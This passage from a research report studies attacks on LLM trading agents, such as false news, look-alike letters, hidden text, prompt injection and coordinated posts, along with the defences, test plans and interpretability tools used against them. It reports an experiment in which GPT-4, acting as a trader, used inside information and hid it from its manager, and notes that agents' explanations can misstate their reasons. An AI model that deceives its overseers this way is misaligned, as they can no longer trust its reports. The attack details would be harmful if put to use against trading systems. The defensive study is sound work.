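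Their other results suggest that real agents would react less uniformly than the argument assumes. Suppose 1,000 agents follow Halden when the false report of an investigation appears. Agents that own no shares may have nothing to sell, and some that do own shares were going to sell anyway. Others that were about to buy will only cancel the purchase, which removes demand but adds no sales. Conservative agents may do nothing. Agents with the same model and feed could respond differently because their owners have different holdings and settings.

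Timing also matters because orders spread over a day would move the price much less than the same orders placed within a few seconds, and would leave time for someone to deny the report. The tests gave each agent one decision per day, whereas real agents may check the news every minute, every hour or only when a price crosses a threshold.

None of the studies measures how far such orders would move a price, or how many real agents read the same posts. Researchers could test much of the argument in simulation. They could give several hundred agents different models, owners' instructions, holdings and schedules, show them all the same false report, and record the time and direction of each order. Feeding those orders into a simulated exchange would show how many agents it takes to move the price of a small stock. Brokers could help by publishing how many of their customers' agents subscribe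 to the same news or social media service.

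## Which defences work, and what they cost

An operator can check a post's characters, its wording, its source or the trading order it leads to. Each check misses some attacks, and most also block or delay some genuine news. The table lists the checks in sequence, from incoming text to outgoing order.

| Defence | Stops | Misses | Main cost | Results on financial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning characters and hidden text | Known disguises | Ordinary words, new disguises | Damage to a few genuine items | Yes, for look-alike letters |
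| Adversarial training | Rewordings like those in training | Other rewordings, false reports | Retraining, some accuracy | Mostly tested on other text |
| Certified robustness | Every listed word swap | Everything off the list, false reports | Computing time, some accuracy | Mostly tested on other text |
| Filtering one item at a time | Text with an odd style | Well-written false reports | Blocked news | Tested on general news |
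| Separate analysts and an aggregator | Many false reports | Claims that convince most analysts | Slower decisions | Yes, in small tests |
| Source checks | Unknown or unconfirmed sources | Hacked accounts, copied reports | Late trades | Simulation only |
| Position limits | Large losses from one report | Repeated small losses | Smaller gains on true news | Simulation only |
| Automatic halts | Sell-offs by many agents | A single deceived agent | False halts | Simulation only |

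Account detectors and robust averages can run alongside these defences. They limit the influence of large numbers of posts but do little against a single false report that an agent treats as credible.

### Cleaning the text

Cleaning the text takes the least computing time of any defence and works well against known disguises. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes in a headline with the Latin letters they resemble. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline.

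Standard Unicode normalization does not convert a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles, because it treats them as different characters. The operator needs a separate table of look-alikes, and no such table is complete. A punctuation mark can also stand in for a letter. Replacing that mark everywhere would repair disguised names but damage genuine headlines that use it as punctuation, and Rizvani and colleagues found one such headline in Refinitiv's data.

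Of four popular scraping libraries, only newspaper3k strips hidden text by default. But a cleaner that removes only text marked as hidden will miss text that is too small to read or almost the same colour as the background. Comparing the raw text with what a reader would see on the page is safer. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both versions, record where and when they obtained each headline, and disclose how they clean it. A mismatch is useful evidence, since an honest publisher has little reason to hide words in a headline. The system could hold any trade based on that item until a person has checked it.

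Switching to a more robust model costs more than cleaning. With o3, a day of look-alikes changed the trading system's return over the 14-month backtest by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with an average loss of 3.7 points with FinBERT. But without an attack, the o3 system earned 2.4 points less. Since o3 saves about 3.2 points per attack, switching would pay for itself only if attacks came in roughly three out of four such periods. These figures are rough because they come from one backtest, but cleaning protects better against this particular attack and costs almost nothing.

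### Training and certifying the classifier

Adversarial training is meant to stop a model from misreading ordinary synonyms, which cleaning can't remove. The developer searches for small changes that fool the model, adds the changed sentences to the training data with their original labels, and retrains the model. The new model has new weaknesses, so the developer usually repeats the search several times.

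A developer could train FinBERT on reworded sentences so that it scores a loss that "fell" the same as a loss that "narrowed". This may not help with kinds of rewording that were absent from training, and people need to check that each reworded sentence still has the right label. Training takes computing time and can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't train it this way.

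Certified robustness gives a stronger but narrower guarantee. The developer lists the permitted replacements for each word, and a certificate for a given post guarantees that no combination of them changes the model's label. If eight words each have four permitted replacements, the post has 5⁸, or 390,625, possible versions, including the original. The certificate covers all of them, while testing only a sample could miss a version that changes the label.

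For example, suppose a very simple model adds up one number per word and labels a post negative if the total is below 0. The Halden shareholder's post totals -0.8. If word replacements could raise the total by at most 0.5, no version can exceed -0.3, so the label is certain to stay negative. If they could raise it by 0.9, the total might reach +0.1, so the post gets no certificate.

Two methods can certify that no permitted rewording of a post would change the label a neural network gives it. The first calculates the highest and lowest value that each part of the network could reach under those rewordings. These ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify posts whose label is stable. The second classifies many randomly reworded copies of the post and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the developer can prove, with a stated level of confidence,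 that no permitted rewording would overturn the result. This can take hundreds or thousands of model runs per post.

The certificate covers only the listed replacements, not added sentences, full paraphrases or look-alike letters, and it doesn't guarantee that the original label was right. A bad list can do harm. Automatic methods sometimes treat opposites such as "profit" and "loss" as related words, and a model certified against that swap would be guaranteed to keep the same label even when the swap changes the meaning.

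A certificate also doesn't protect against a false claim. If someone invents an investigation of Halden, the model should rate the text as negative, and the certificate guarantees that it will, however the attacker words the claim. Researchers have developed both methods mainly on film reviews and other general text, so an operator should treat them as unproven on financial posts.

### Why text alone can't reveal a false report

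Wang and Saxena conclude that a filter that examines each post separately can't block more invented reports without blocking a similar share of genuine ones. For example, a true report that Halden's chief executive had been arrested and an invented one could both name a source and sound urgent, so the filter couldn't tell from the text which was true. Wang and Saxena's test of credibility cues supports their conclusion, since the named source and urgent phrasing that made the fake arrest report effective also appear in real breaking news.

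To compare two filters fairly, a tester should adjust both until they block the same share of genuine news, say 5%, and then count the attacks that still succeed against each.

The choice of genuine news used to test a filter matters just as much. Suppose a feed contains 10,000 genuine items, of which 50 report arrests, investigations or sudden resignations. A filter that blocks 40 of those 50 and nothing else has a false positive rate of 0.4% on the whole feed, but 80% on the reports that matter most to a trader. An auditor should therefore ask for both figures.

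Filters do better when false reports have a recognizable style, though the attacker can change it. Lu and Zhang tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Their LLM-written false articles were much more predictable than real news. The filter removed every false article when its threshold was set to block 5% of genuine ones. When they made the LLM write less predictably, the filter removed only 31% of the false articles. The remaining articles moved 67% of eligible forecasts above 50%, compared with 74% without a filter. Financial feeds would probably produce more false positives than general news, because automated price alerts are also very predictable.

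Filtering for relevance can help the attacker. On a scale from 1 to 6, the forecaster's relevance check gave false articles an average of 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4. A more cautious version of the forecaster kept at most five articles instead of ten and had instructions to discount speculation. On average, 3.7 of the five it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the original, and false articles misled it slightly more often.

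### Splitting the decision among several agents

Wang and Saxena also tested three ways of dividing the decision among LLM agents. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the aggregator design, three analysts, covering company fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment, report separately to an aggregator, which advises the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader acts on the full record. The table shows how often an attack changed the decision.

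| What the attacker adds | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A vague shift in mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented readings of technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

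The invented story appeared in an earlier agent's output in every run, even with the aggregator. The aggregator helped at the last step by giving the trader a hedged summary instead of the raw report, and the trader usually didn't act on it. In the debate, the analysts convinced one another, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

The differences are large, but the test used only eight stocks, one text for each kind of attack and five repeats. The averages also count an attack as successful when the decision differs from the single agent's clean decision. Measured against each team's own clean decision, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the aggregator, 31% against the chain and 84% against the debate. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and there seems to be no published retest on newer models.

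Wang and Saxena put the aggregator's false positive rate at about zero, but they measured it on the ordinary daily feed and did not test whether the team would act on a genuine report of an arrest. In the first minutes after a real arrest, the company's accounts and price indicators may show nothing unusual, so the aggregator might hedge the true report just as it hedged the false one. Only a test with genuine reports would show whether its 9% reflects good judgement or a general reluctance to act on news.

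Sua and colleagues tested other team designs with invented negative posts about Apple. The table shows the results when these made up 75% of the posts the social media analyst read. Each figure is the change from a run without invented posts. Changes in one-month returns are in percentage points.

| Design | Final forecast, GPT-4o-mini | Return, GPT-4o-mini | Return, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
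| Single agent | -1.39 | -5.4 | -4.7 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | -0.59 | -4.4 | -6.1 |
| Two coordinators who confer | -0.48 | -1.4 | -1.9 |
| One bullish and one bearish coordinator | -0.59 | -1.3 | -0.9 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping roles | -0.40 | -0.8 | -0.7 |

Designs with more coordinators had smaller losses on both models. But the attack shifted the final forecast as much in the design with bullish and bearish coordinators as in the one with a single coordinator, so a smaller shift in belief can't explain the two-sided design's smaller loss. That design may have held less stock to begin with, and the comparison gives only changes, not each design's return without an attack. With Qwen, the single agent lost less than the basic team at this level of attack, although Sua and colleagues call the single agent consistently brittle. These results, too, come from a single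 month of Apple shares.

Conferring seems to have helped here, whereas debate failed in Wang and Saxena's test. One likely reason is that extra analysts help more when they have independent information. Sua and colleagues planted posts only in the social media analyst's feed, so the other two analysts still had clean evidence. In Wang and Saxena's debate, all three read the same contaminated feed.

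Na and colleagues tested single agents and teams on five assets over 61 trading days. Every team design they tried on GPT-4.1 resisted attacks better than a single agent. The single agent made the purchase the attacker wanted on 70% of eligible days, compared with 29–48% for the teams. But no design was best throughout. Against false news meant to cause buying, a majority vote among three analysts was the worst on GPT-4.1, at 44%, and the best on Qwen3-235B, at 43%. Against false news meant to cause selling, the vote almost never failed on GPT-4.1.

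A majority vote protects the decision from one misled analyst only if the other two agree. On 45% of eligible days, at least one of those two already favoured buying, so misleading the third was enough for a majority. When the researchers attacked two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 69%. The vote also had the largest gains to lose, as it beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12 percentage points without an attack but roughly matched it under attack.

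Comparing the news with price history is another way to add independent evidence. In the AutoRedTrader tests, this reduced changed decisions from 16 to 11 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A price check can also mislead, because genuine news may arrive before the price moves, and false news may already have moved the price by the time the agent checks.

### Checking the source

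A list of approved publishers can block false articles from obscure websites, but not those that imitate a publisher on the list. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, false articles from obscure websites had no measurable effect, and accuracy on clean news didn't fall. But when the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, they misled the forecaster as often as they had without the list. The check must therefore rely on something an attacker can't copy, such as a verified web domain or a digital signature. For a system that trades on social media, an approved list would also exclude most of the posts it was built to read.

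Wang and Saxena propose acting only on claims that the company concerned has signed, for instance in a filing with the SEC, but they did not test this. The rule would have stopped the fake Vinci press release, unless someone had stolen Vinci's signing key. But a signature proves only who made a claim, and the companies in the SEC's paid-article cases often took part in the promotion. The rule also excludes rumours and other people's investigations of a company, because the company doesn't sign those. It can delay action on real news too, since American companies generally have four business days to file a required report of an event such as their finance chief's resignation.

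Another proposed defence is to wait until independent feeds agree before acting on a report. This would catch more false reports, but it is hard to establish that feeds are independent. In 2025, for example, a false tariff headline passed from X to CNBC to Reuters. An operator would need to trace each report to its origin and count reports with the same origin only once.

Taking the median of estimates from separate articles works only while genuine reports outnumber false ones. Lu and Zhang tested this defence by having their forecaster make a separate estimate from each article. With one false article per question, the attack's success rate fell to 18%, not far above the 12–13% that occurred by chance. With five, it was 52%. The method also made forecasts on clean news more accurate, so it is worth using even though a persistent attacker can defeat it.

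*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 published designs for trading agents. None both recorded where each item came from and checked it against a second source before trading. The study also replayed four real hoaxes, including a fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the American technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. The hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so a check of the source's label alone would probably have passed all four.

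### Limiting the order

Wang and Saxena suggest capping the trade that any single unconfirmed item can cause, which limits the loss when a system can't tell whether a report is true. If the agent in their backtest put its usual $16,000 into a stock because of a false report and the stock fell 10%, it would lose about $1,600. A cap of 5% of its $20,000 buying power would reduce the order to $1,000 and the loss to $100. It would also reduce the gain from a true report by the same proportion.

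The cap should apply to each stock over a period, not to each item, because an attacker could otherwise build up the same position by posting 16 different claims. It should also rely on evidence from outside the model, because a rule that allows larger orders when the model's confidence is higher could make an attack worse. In Rizvani and colleagues' test, o3's average confidence rose when hidden text was present. Wang and Saxena included a cap of this kind in their test software but reported no results for it.

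Of the 15 published designs in the audit, seven had released code, and none of those seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM. One of them, QuantAgent, lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. These are research prototypes with no connection to a broker, so the audit doesn't show what funds or brokers use. The findings still matter because people copy these prototypes. The most popular, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

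According to Wang and Saxena, US rules require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all open orders at once. The credit and capital limits catch orders that are too large, but they would not catch a normal-sized order based on false information.

After testing single agents, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with many agents. They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. Although these models are newer than those tested earlier, they sold in 77%, 100% and 100% of cases respectively, nearly always the whole position. When 400 simulated agents behaved this way, the price of a thinly traded stock fell by an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point. Wang and Saxena then added controls one at a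 time.

| Control | Average deepest fall after the false report |
|---|---|
| None | About 9.6% |
| Stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% | 3.6% |
| Freeze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Require a second source | 0.1% |

The last result follows from the researchers' assumptions that the false report had no second source and that the check always worked. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

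The result for the freeze is more convincing because the freeze doesn't depend on judging the news. It caused between 0 and 2.4 unnecessary halts per calm hour, depending on the model. But it protects only against the sell-off. If a false report deceives one agent trading a large stock, the price hardly moves and the freeze never starts.

A loss limit that stopped the agent from trading reduced the damage, but a conventional stop-loss that sold at the same point made it far worse. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of selling triggered the next.

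These numbers depend on the simulated market. In most runs, every agent had the same four-minute decision cycle. When cycles varied between one and ten minutes, a crash of at least 5% occurred in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% of runs with 600. The simulation also included traders who knew the stock's true value and bought the stock when it was cheap. Real small stocks may not have such traders.

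### The price of waiting

An operator who waits for confirmation misses the early price. Suppose acting at once on a true report earns 1% more than waiting, and acting on a false one loses 4%. If p is the share of such reports that are false, waiting pays when 4p > 1 - p, or when p is above 20%. In general, waiting pays when p exceeds g / (g + l), where g is the gain from acting early on a true report and l is the loss from acting early on a false one. An operator can estimate these values from past trades, separately for large and small stocks.

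Vinci denied the hoax about it four minutes after the first headline, so a short wait would have been enough. With a tiny company, nobody may ever issue a denial, and the price can stay inflated for months. A sensible rule for such companies is to treat a lack of confirmation as a reason not to trade, however long it lasts.

Wang and Saxena object that news loses its value within seconds or minutes. That is a good objection for a professional firm with fast systems, but a weaker one for a retail agent, which competes with those firms and has probably missed the best price already. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. For a system that trades once a day, a ten-minute check is a negligible delay.

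### A test plan

An auditor can compare defences with the following procedure:

1. Record the exact model version, instructions, filters, trading limits and holdings. Test the system both with and without shares in the company.
2. Collect genuine items from after the model's training data ends. Include ordinary posts, forum slang and automated alerts, and at least 300 genuine reports of dramatic events.
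3. Write new false reports in the same form as the genuine ones, and insert them in the feed without labels. Add altered wording, hidden text, prompt injection and groups of coordinated posts.
4. Run the system several times on the clean feed, and again with harmless text of the same length added.
5. Adjust each defence to the same false positive rate on the genuine dramatic reports, such as 5%, and measure the attack success rate. Repeat at other rates.
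6. Test each defence alone and then all of them together. Record the delay, the largest order an attack caused, and the profit missed on true news.
7. Give a second tester a full description of the defences and a fixed number of attempts to get past them. Report the results before and after.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

The second step uses 300 genuine reports because if a defence wrongly blocks none of them, its true false positive rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. With only 100 reports, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Running the same report many times doesn't help much, because the answers are usually almost identical.

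Tests need new false reports because models may remember famous ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of runs after reading the Associated Press hoax of 2013, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of runs.

Most studies leave out the seventh step. All three defences that Lu and Zhang tested looked strong at first but failed once the attacker made an easy adjustment. Wang and Saxena tried an attack designed for the debate team but none designed for the aggregator, so the aggregator's 9% was measured only against attackers who didn't know it was there. The second tester should not have helped to build the defences, and should write new attacks instead of editing the ones the developers used for tuning.

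## What interpretability methods catch

When a trading system sells Halden Robotics shares for no obvious reason, an investigator wants to know which input drove the decision, what it changed inside the model, and whether it was false. Interpretability methods, which examine how a model turns input into output, can trace the influence of a word, a post or a group of accounts, and can sometimes show what changed inside the model. They can't establish whether a claim is false, because a model can process an invented report the same way as a true one.

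### Which words moved the score

Attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, so the output has to be expressed as a single number. For FinBERT, *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses the usual score, which is the positive probability minus the negative probability.

LIME, a common attribution method, repeatedly removes random sets of words from a post, records the sentiment model's score each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. A word's attribution is its weight in the linear model. The explanation therefore describes the linear model rather than the sentiment model itself, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises checking how closely the two models agree on texts similar to the post.

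SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For a post of d words, the attribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only those words remain. The result is the change in score from adding a word, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

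Suppose the model reads only "not" and "good" from the Halden shareholder's post, and scores 0 with neither word, +0.5 for "good" alone, -0.1 for "not" alone and -0.6 for both. Adding "not" changes the score by -0.1 if it comes first and by -1.1 if "good" is already there, so its attribution is the average, -0.6. Adding "good" changes the score by +0.5 if it comes first and by -0.5 if "not" is already there, so its attribution is 0. The two attributions add up to the score for both words, -0.6. The 0 is easy to misread, because deleting "good" from the pair would still move the score from -0.6 to -0.1.

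The shareholder's post has 15 words, which make 32,768 possible sets of words, so programs usually test only a sample. *FinLLM-KG* (2026), which describes a trading system that scores whole articles, uses a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP to attribute the score to sentences. SHAP has an advantage over LIME here because its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a chosen baseline, while LIME's may not.

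Another option is to rank words by the size of their gradients. This is faster because it takes one backward pass, but it requires white-box access.

Attribution could help explain why FinBERT often keeps its label when a word swap reverses a sentence's meaning. Cioboata and Bildea argue that the model's attention is concentrated on verbs and numbers, such as "dropped" and "-16%", rather than nouns such as "losses", but they publish no attention measurements to support this. They also tested whether changes in the number of tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, explained the result. FinBERT kept its label in 90.8% of sentences whose token count stayed the same and 91.7% of those whose count changed, but the second group had only about 12 sentences. An auditor with a copy of FinBERT could test the attention theory by comparing the Shapley values of the noun and the verb before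 and after each swap.

### Detecting altered wording

If an attacker flips a label by changing one word, hiding that word may flip it back. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector on this idea. It hides each word in turn and records how strongly the model still favours its original label. In one example, the model correctly labels a film review negative, and still does when the word "worst" is hidden. Replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" changes the label to positive. Hiding either replacement makes it negative again.

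The detector reached an F1 score of about 92 out of 100 on IMDb film reviews. F1 combines the share of the detector's flags that are correct with the share of altered texts it catches. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which the detector had not trained on, F1 was only 69 to 76. Those reviews are mostly single sentences, and posts about stocks are often just as short. The short length may explain the drop, because hiding one genuine word in a short text can also flip the label.

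The method in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks a text's words by importance, hides the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the model's internal representation of the text moves. The representation moved about 1.9 times as far for altered text as for ordinary text. A small network then used the pattern of movement to classify each text as altered or ordinary.

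Tests of the method covered three datasets, three attacks and two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The abstract reports accuracy above 85%. When gradients were used to rank the words, accuracy averaged about 88%, but five of the 18 results fell below 85%, and the lowest was 75.5%. The detector's performance also depended on which attacks it was trained on. After training on attacks that change characters within words, its F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on attacks that replace whole words with others that fit the context.

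As with account detectors, most flags would be wrong in a live feed where altered posts are rare. With a 15% error rate and 20 altered posts among 10,000, only 17 of 1,514 flags would be right.

There seems to be no published test of attribution-based detection on a market sentiment model. The method could produce even more false alarms on such a model, because FinBERT is sensitive to ordinary paraphrases, which may make honest financial writing look as unstable as an attack.

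An attacker can also target the explanation by choosing words that flip the label but receive low attributions, so that an investigator who checks only the top-ranked words misses them. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a guarantee against this for classifiers that label many random samples of a text's words and adopt the most common label. The method ranks each word by how often the samples containing it received that label. Since an altered word can affect only the samples that contain it, words that change the result tend to rank high. For a given limit on the number of altered words, the method calculates how many of them must appear near the top.

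Deleting the top-ranked 10% of words changed the label of 98% of attacked IMDb reviews. The figure was about 85% when ordinary Shapley values ranked the words and 28% when LIME did, but Wang and Jia applied those two methods to a single classifier to save computing time, which probably put the methods at a disadvantage. Deletion also changed the label of 60% of unattacked reviews, so a changed label does not prove tampering. The base classifier was BERT, a 2018 model, and the tests did not cover financial sentiment.

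### Removing a group of posts

Each post in a coordinated campaign may have little effect on its own, so an investigator should also remove whole groups of posts. In this method, called leave-one-group-out analysis, the investigator groups the posts, removes one group, recalculates the sentiment score with the same rules, then puts the group back and repeats with the next.

Suppose a system has scored 60 posts about Halden. Thirty score -0.80 each and come from accounts that keep posting in the same half-hours. Another 12 repeat a headline about a new contract and score +0.40 each. The remaining 18 average 0.

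| Posts removed | Posts left | Sentiment score | Order, if the price forecast points down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | -0.32 | Sell |
| One post from the linked accounts | 59 | -0.31 | Sell |
| All 30 posts from the linked accounts | 30 | +0.16 | None |
| The 12 posts repeating the headline | 48 | -0.50 | Sell |
| The other 18 posts | 42 | -0.46 | Sell |

Removing the linked accounts turns the score from negative to positive and cancels the sale, while removing any one of their posts changes almost nothing. As a check, the investigator can repeat the test with many random sets of 30 posts. In this example, the score would usually stay between about -0.45 and -0.19, so the number of posts removed doesn't explain the reversal.

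The investigator must group accounts by behaviour, such as shared posting times or links, rather than by their scores. Removing the 30 most negative posts would raise the score on any day, even if their writers had not coordinated. If removing a group's posts reverses the model's reading, that proves only that the group had influence. Thirty sincere shareholders reacting to the same bad results could have had the same effect.

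Repetition can hide a group's influence. If two groups spread the same invented report to a trading agent, removing either group's posts may leave the agent's decision unchanged, and both groups will look harmless. The investigator should therefore also remove every item that repeats the claim, whoever posted it.

Investigators need to run a trading agent repeatedly, because it may not make the same decision twice. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Suppose Halden's agent sells in 45 of 50 runs with the suspect posts and in 12 of 50 without them. The posts raised the share of runs that ended in a sale by 66 percentage points. The investigator must also restore the agent's memory to its state before the posts arrived, because a stored conclusion may keep causing sales after the posts are removed.

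### Probes and Market Signal Injection

While a language model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "attacked" or "normal", from those numbers. To build one, a developer runs the model on labeled texts, saves the activations from one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The developer then tests the probe on runs that were not used in training.

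In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) used probes on LLM agents that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The attacker changed the market description that one firm's agent received, for instance by writing prices as words or adding a sentence about weakening demand. The changes included no instructions about what price to set. The simulation fixed demand in advance and gave the agent the details of it, so the sentence about demand contained no useful information.

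The gloomy sentence still lowered profits sharply. Lee and Park measured profits on an index where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the most the firms could earn together. The sentence lowered the average index from -0.15 to -3.84 for Gemma-2 9B, from +0.61 to -1.88 for GPT-4o, and from +0.72 to -0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model. Neutral sentences had much smaller effects in the three models where Lee and Park tested them. Deleting the line that held the gloomy sentence reversed much of the drop, but doing this in a real market could also remove useful news.

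The probe experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 simulations per condition. Simple linear probes separated attacked runs from normal ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 in all 11 comparisons. But they did so whether the attack had changed profits a lot or hardly at all.

| Change to the agent's input | Model | Change in profit index | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
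| Prices written as words | Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| A "stabilizing" comment | Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| A gloomy comment | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| A gloomy comment | Gemma-2 9B | 3.69 | 1.00 |

The probes could therefore detect that the input had changed, but not whether the resulting prices were harmful. Their perfect scores may be less impressive than they look, because normal runs contained no comment and a probe could have succeeded by detecting the extra line, regardless of its content. Lee and Park did not train probes to distinguish malicious comments from legitimate ones, or test them on new kinds of attack. They studied pricing agents, so the results don't show how well a probe would work on a market sentiment model.

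Activation-based detectors of prompt injection use the same approach. A developer trains a probe on activations from ordinary text and from text with planted instructions, and the probe learns to detect signs that the model has read a command. A false report contains no command, so the probe may miss it. Lee and Park raise a similar problem with defences that separate instructions from data, since their attack contains no instruction for the model to reject. They conclude that someone needs to test those defences against the attack, but not that it would escape them.

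### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for something its developer chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder can help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations, x, as a combination of more readable features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

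Here b is a constant, each d is a direction representing one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a small share of the features are active at once. People then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

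An investigator could compare which features are active when the model reads a cheerful Halden post and when it reads a version with altered wording. If a feature linked to financial distress is active only for the altered version, that suggests how the model misread that version. The investigator can test this by setting the feature to zero and checking whether the score recovers. Without that test, the investigator can't tell whether the feature caused the misreading or only accompanied it. Feature labels can also mislead, because a feature labeled "fraud" may respond to any mention of a court.

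Ren and colleagues list finance studies that use sparse autoencoders to predict earnings surprises and to explain which companies a model treats as similar. Those tasks differ from detecting manipulation, so the studies don't show whether sparse autoencoder features would expose a campaign. Probes and sparse autoencoders also need access to a model's activations, which an operator who rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

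### Why activations can't reveal a false report

Suppose an agent receives the same report of an investigation at Halden twice, with the same prices and memory, but the report is true the first time and invented the second. The model's activations will be the same both times because the input is identical, apart from tiny numerical variations unrelated to whether the report is true. A probe or sparse autoencoder that reads those activations must therefore give the same output both times.

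A probe might do better when the model has other evidence. If a post claims that Halden's price has doubled while the agent's price feed shows no change, the conflict may be detectable in the activations. The model may also recognize a famous hoax from its training data. If a claim is new and nothing else in the input contradicts it, a probe could at most learn which kinds of report tend to be false, so it would have the same weakness as a filter that uses only the text.

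### An agent's own explanation

An LLM agent can explain its trades, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its decision. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations of their predictions with SHAP. They asked four small open models to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures, and to say whether each feature, such as a company's debt, had a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction.

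On average, the models' answers matched SHAP for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing would match about 33%. Asking for a short reason raised every model's average, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to the features' names, not describing how they had used the features.

The test used tables instead of posts, and the models described features in general rather than individual decisions. They also performed poorly on the tasks, with average AUCs from 0.53 to 0.64. The largest model was Gemma-2 9B, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

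Larger models have also given misleading accounts. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, released in 2023, played a trader. In most runs, it traded on inside information, and it usually concealed this from its manager. They also report that every model tested on prediction-market questions was overconfident, so an agent's stated confidence needs checking as well.

An investigator can test an agent's explanation by changing the input. Suppose the agent writes that it sold Halden because profit margins were falling. The investigator reruns the decision without the margin figures, and the agent still sells. When the investigator removes the invented report instead, the agent keeps its shares. The agent's explanation was wrong. If it had named the report as its reason, it would have explained the decision correctly, even though the report was false.

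### What an investigator needs on record

These tests are possible only if the operator has kept the material needed to repeat the decision. The table combines several records that Ren and colleagues recommend.

| Record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and arrival time | What the system had read before it traded |
| Every memory entry, with the times the agent wrote and read it | Which later trades relied on a false claim |
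| Model version, instructions and settings | Why a rerun gives a different answer |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed the claim on |
| The agent's explanation and stated confidence | Whether its account matches the reruns |
| The order, the limits checked and any human approval | Who or what allowed the trade |
| The broker's confirmation | How many shares the system really traded |
| Reruns with and without the suspect text | Whether the text changed the decision |

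Links between the records are as important as the records themselves. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, an agent acts on an altered headline, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. The links lead back from the day 5 purchase to a stored belief about the company, and from there to the altered headline. Followed forward, they lead to both purchases that relied on the belief, but not to an unrelated bond trade on day 4. The broker's statement shows 2,800 shares where the agent's records show 3,000, because the broker had filled only part of the last order.

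The investigator in that case finds that the original news feed never contained the headline. This check exposes tampering between the feed and the agent, but it wouldn't expose an invented report that someone actually published. To find out whether such a report was false, the investigator would need evidence from outside the system, such as an answer from the company or the regulator.

When several agents make a decision together, it is harder to find where it went wrong. On a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. Operators who investigate only after a loss would miss many changed decisions, because many cost the victim no money.

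Ren and colleagues consider five things essential for reconstructing a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study they reviewed recorded three of the five. They coded many of the studies from summaries, so these counts are provisional. The counts also cover only published research, not the private records of funds and brokers.

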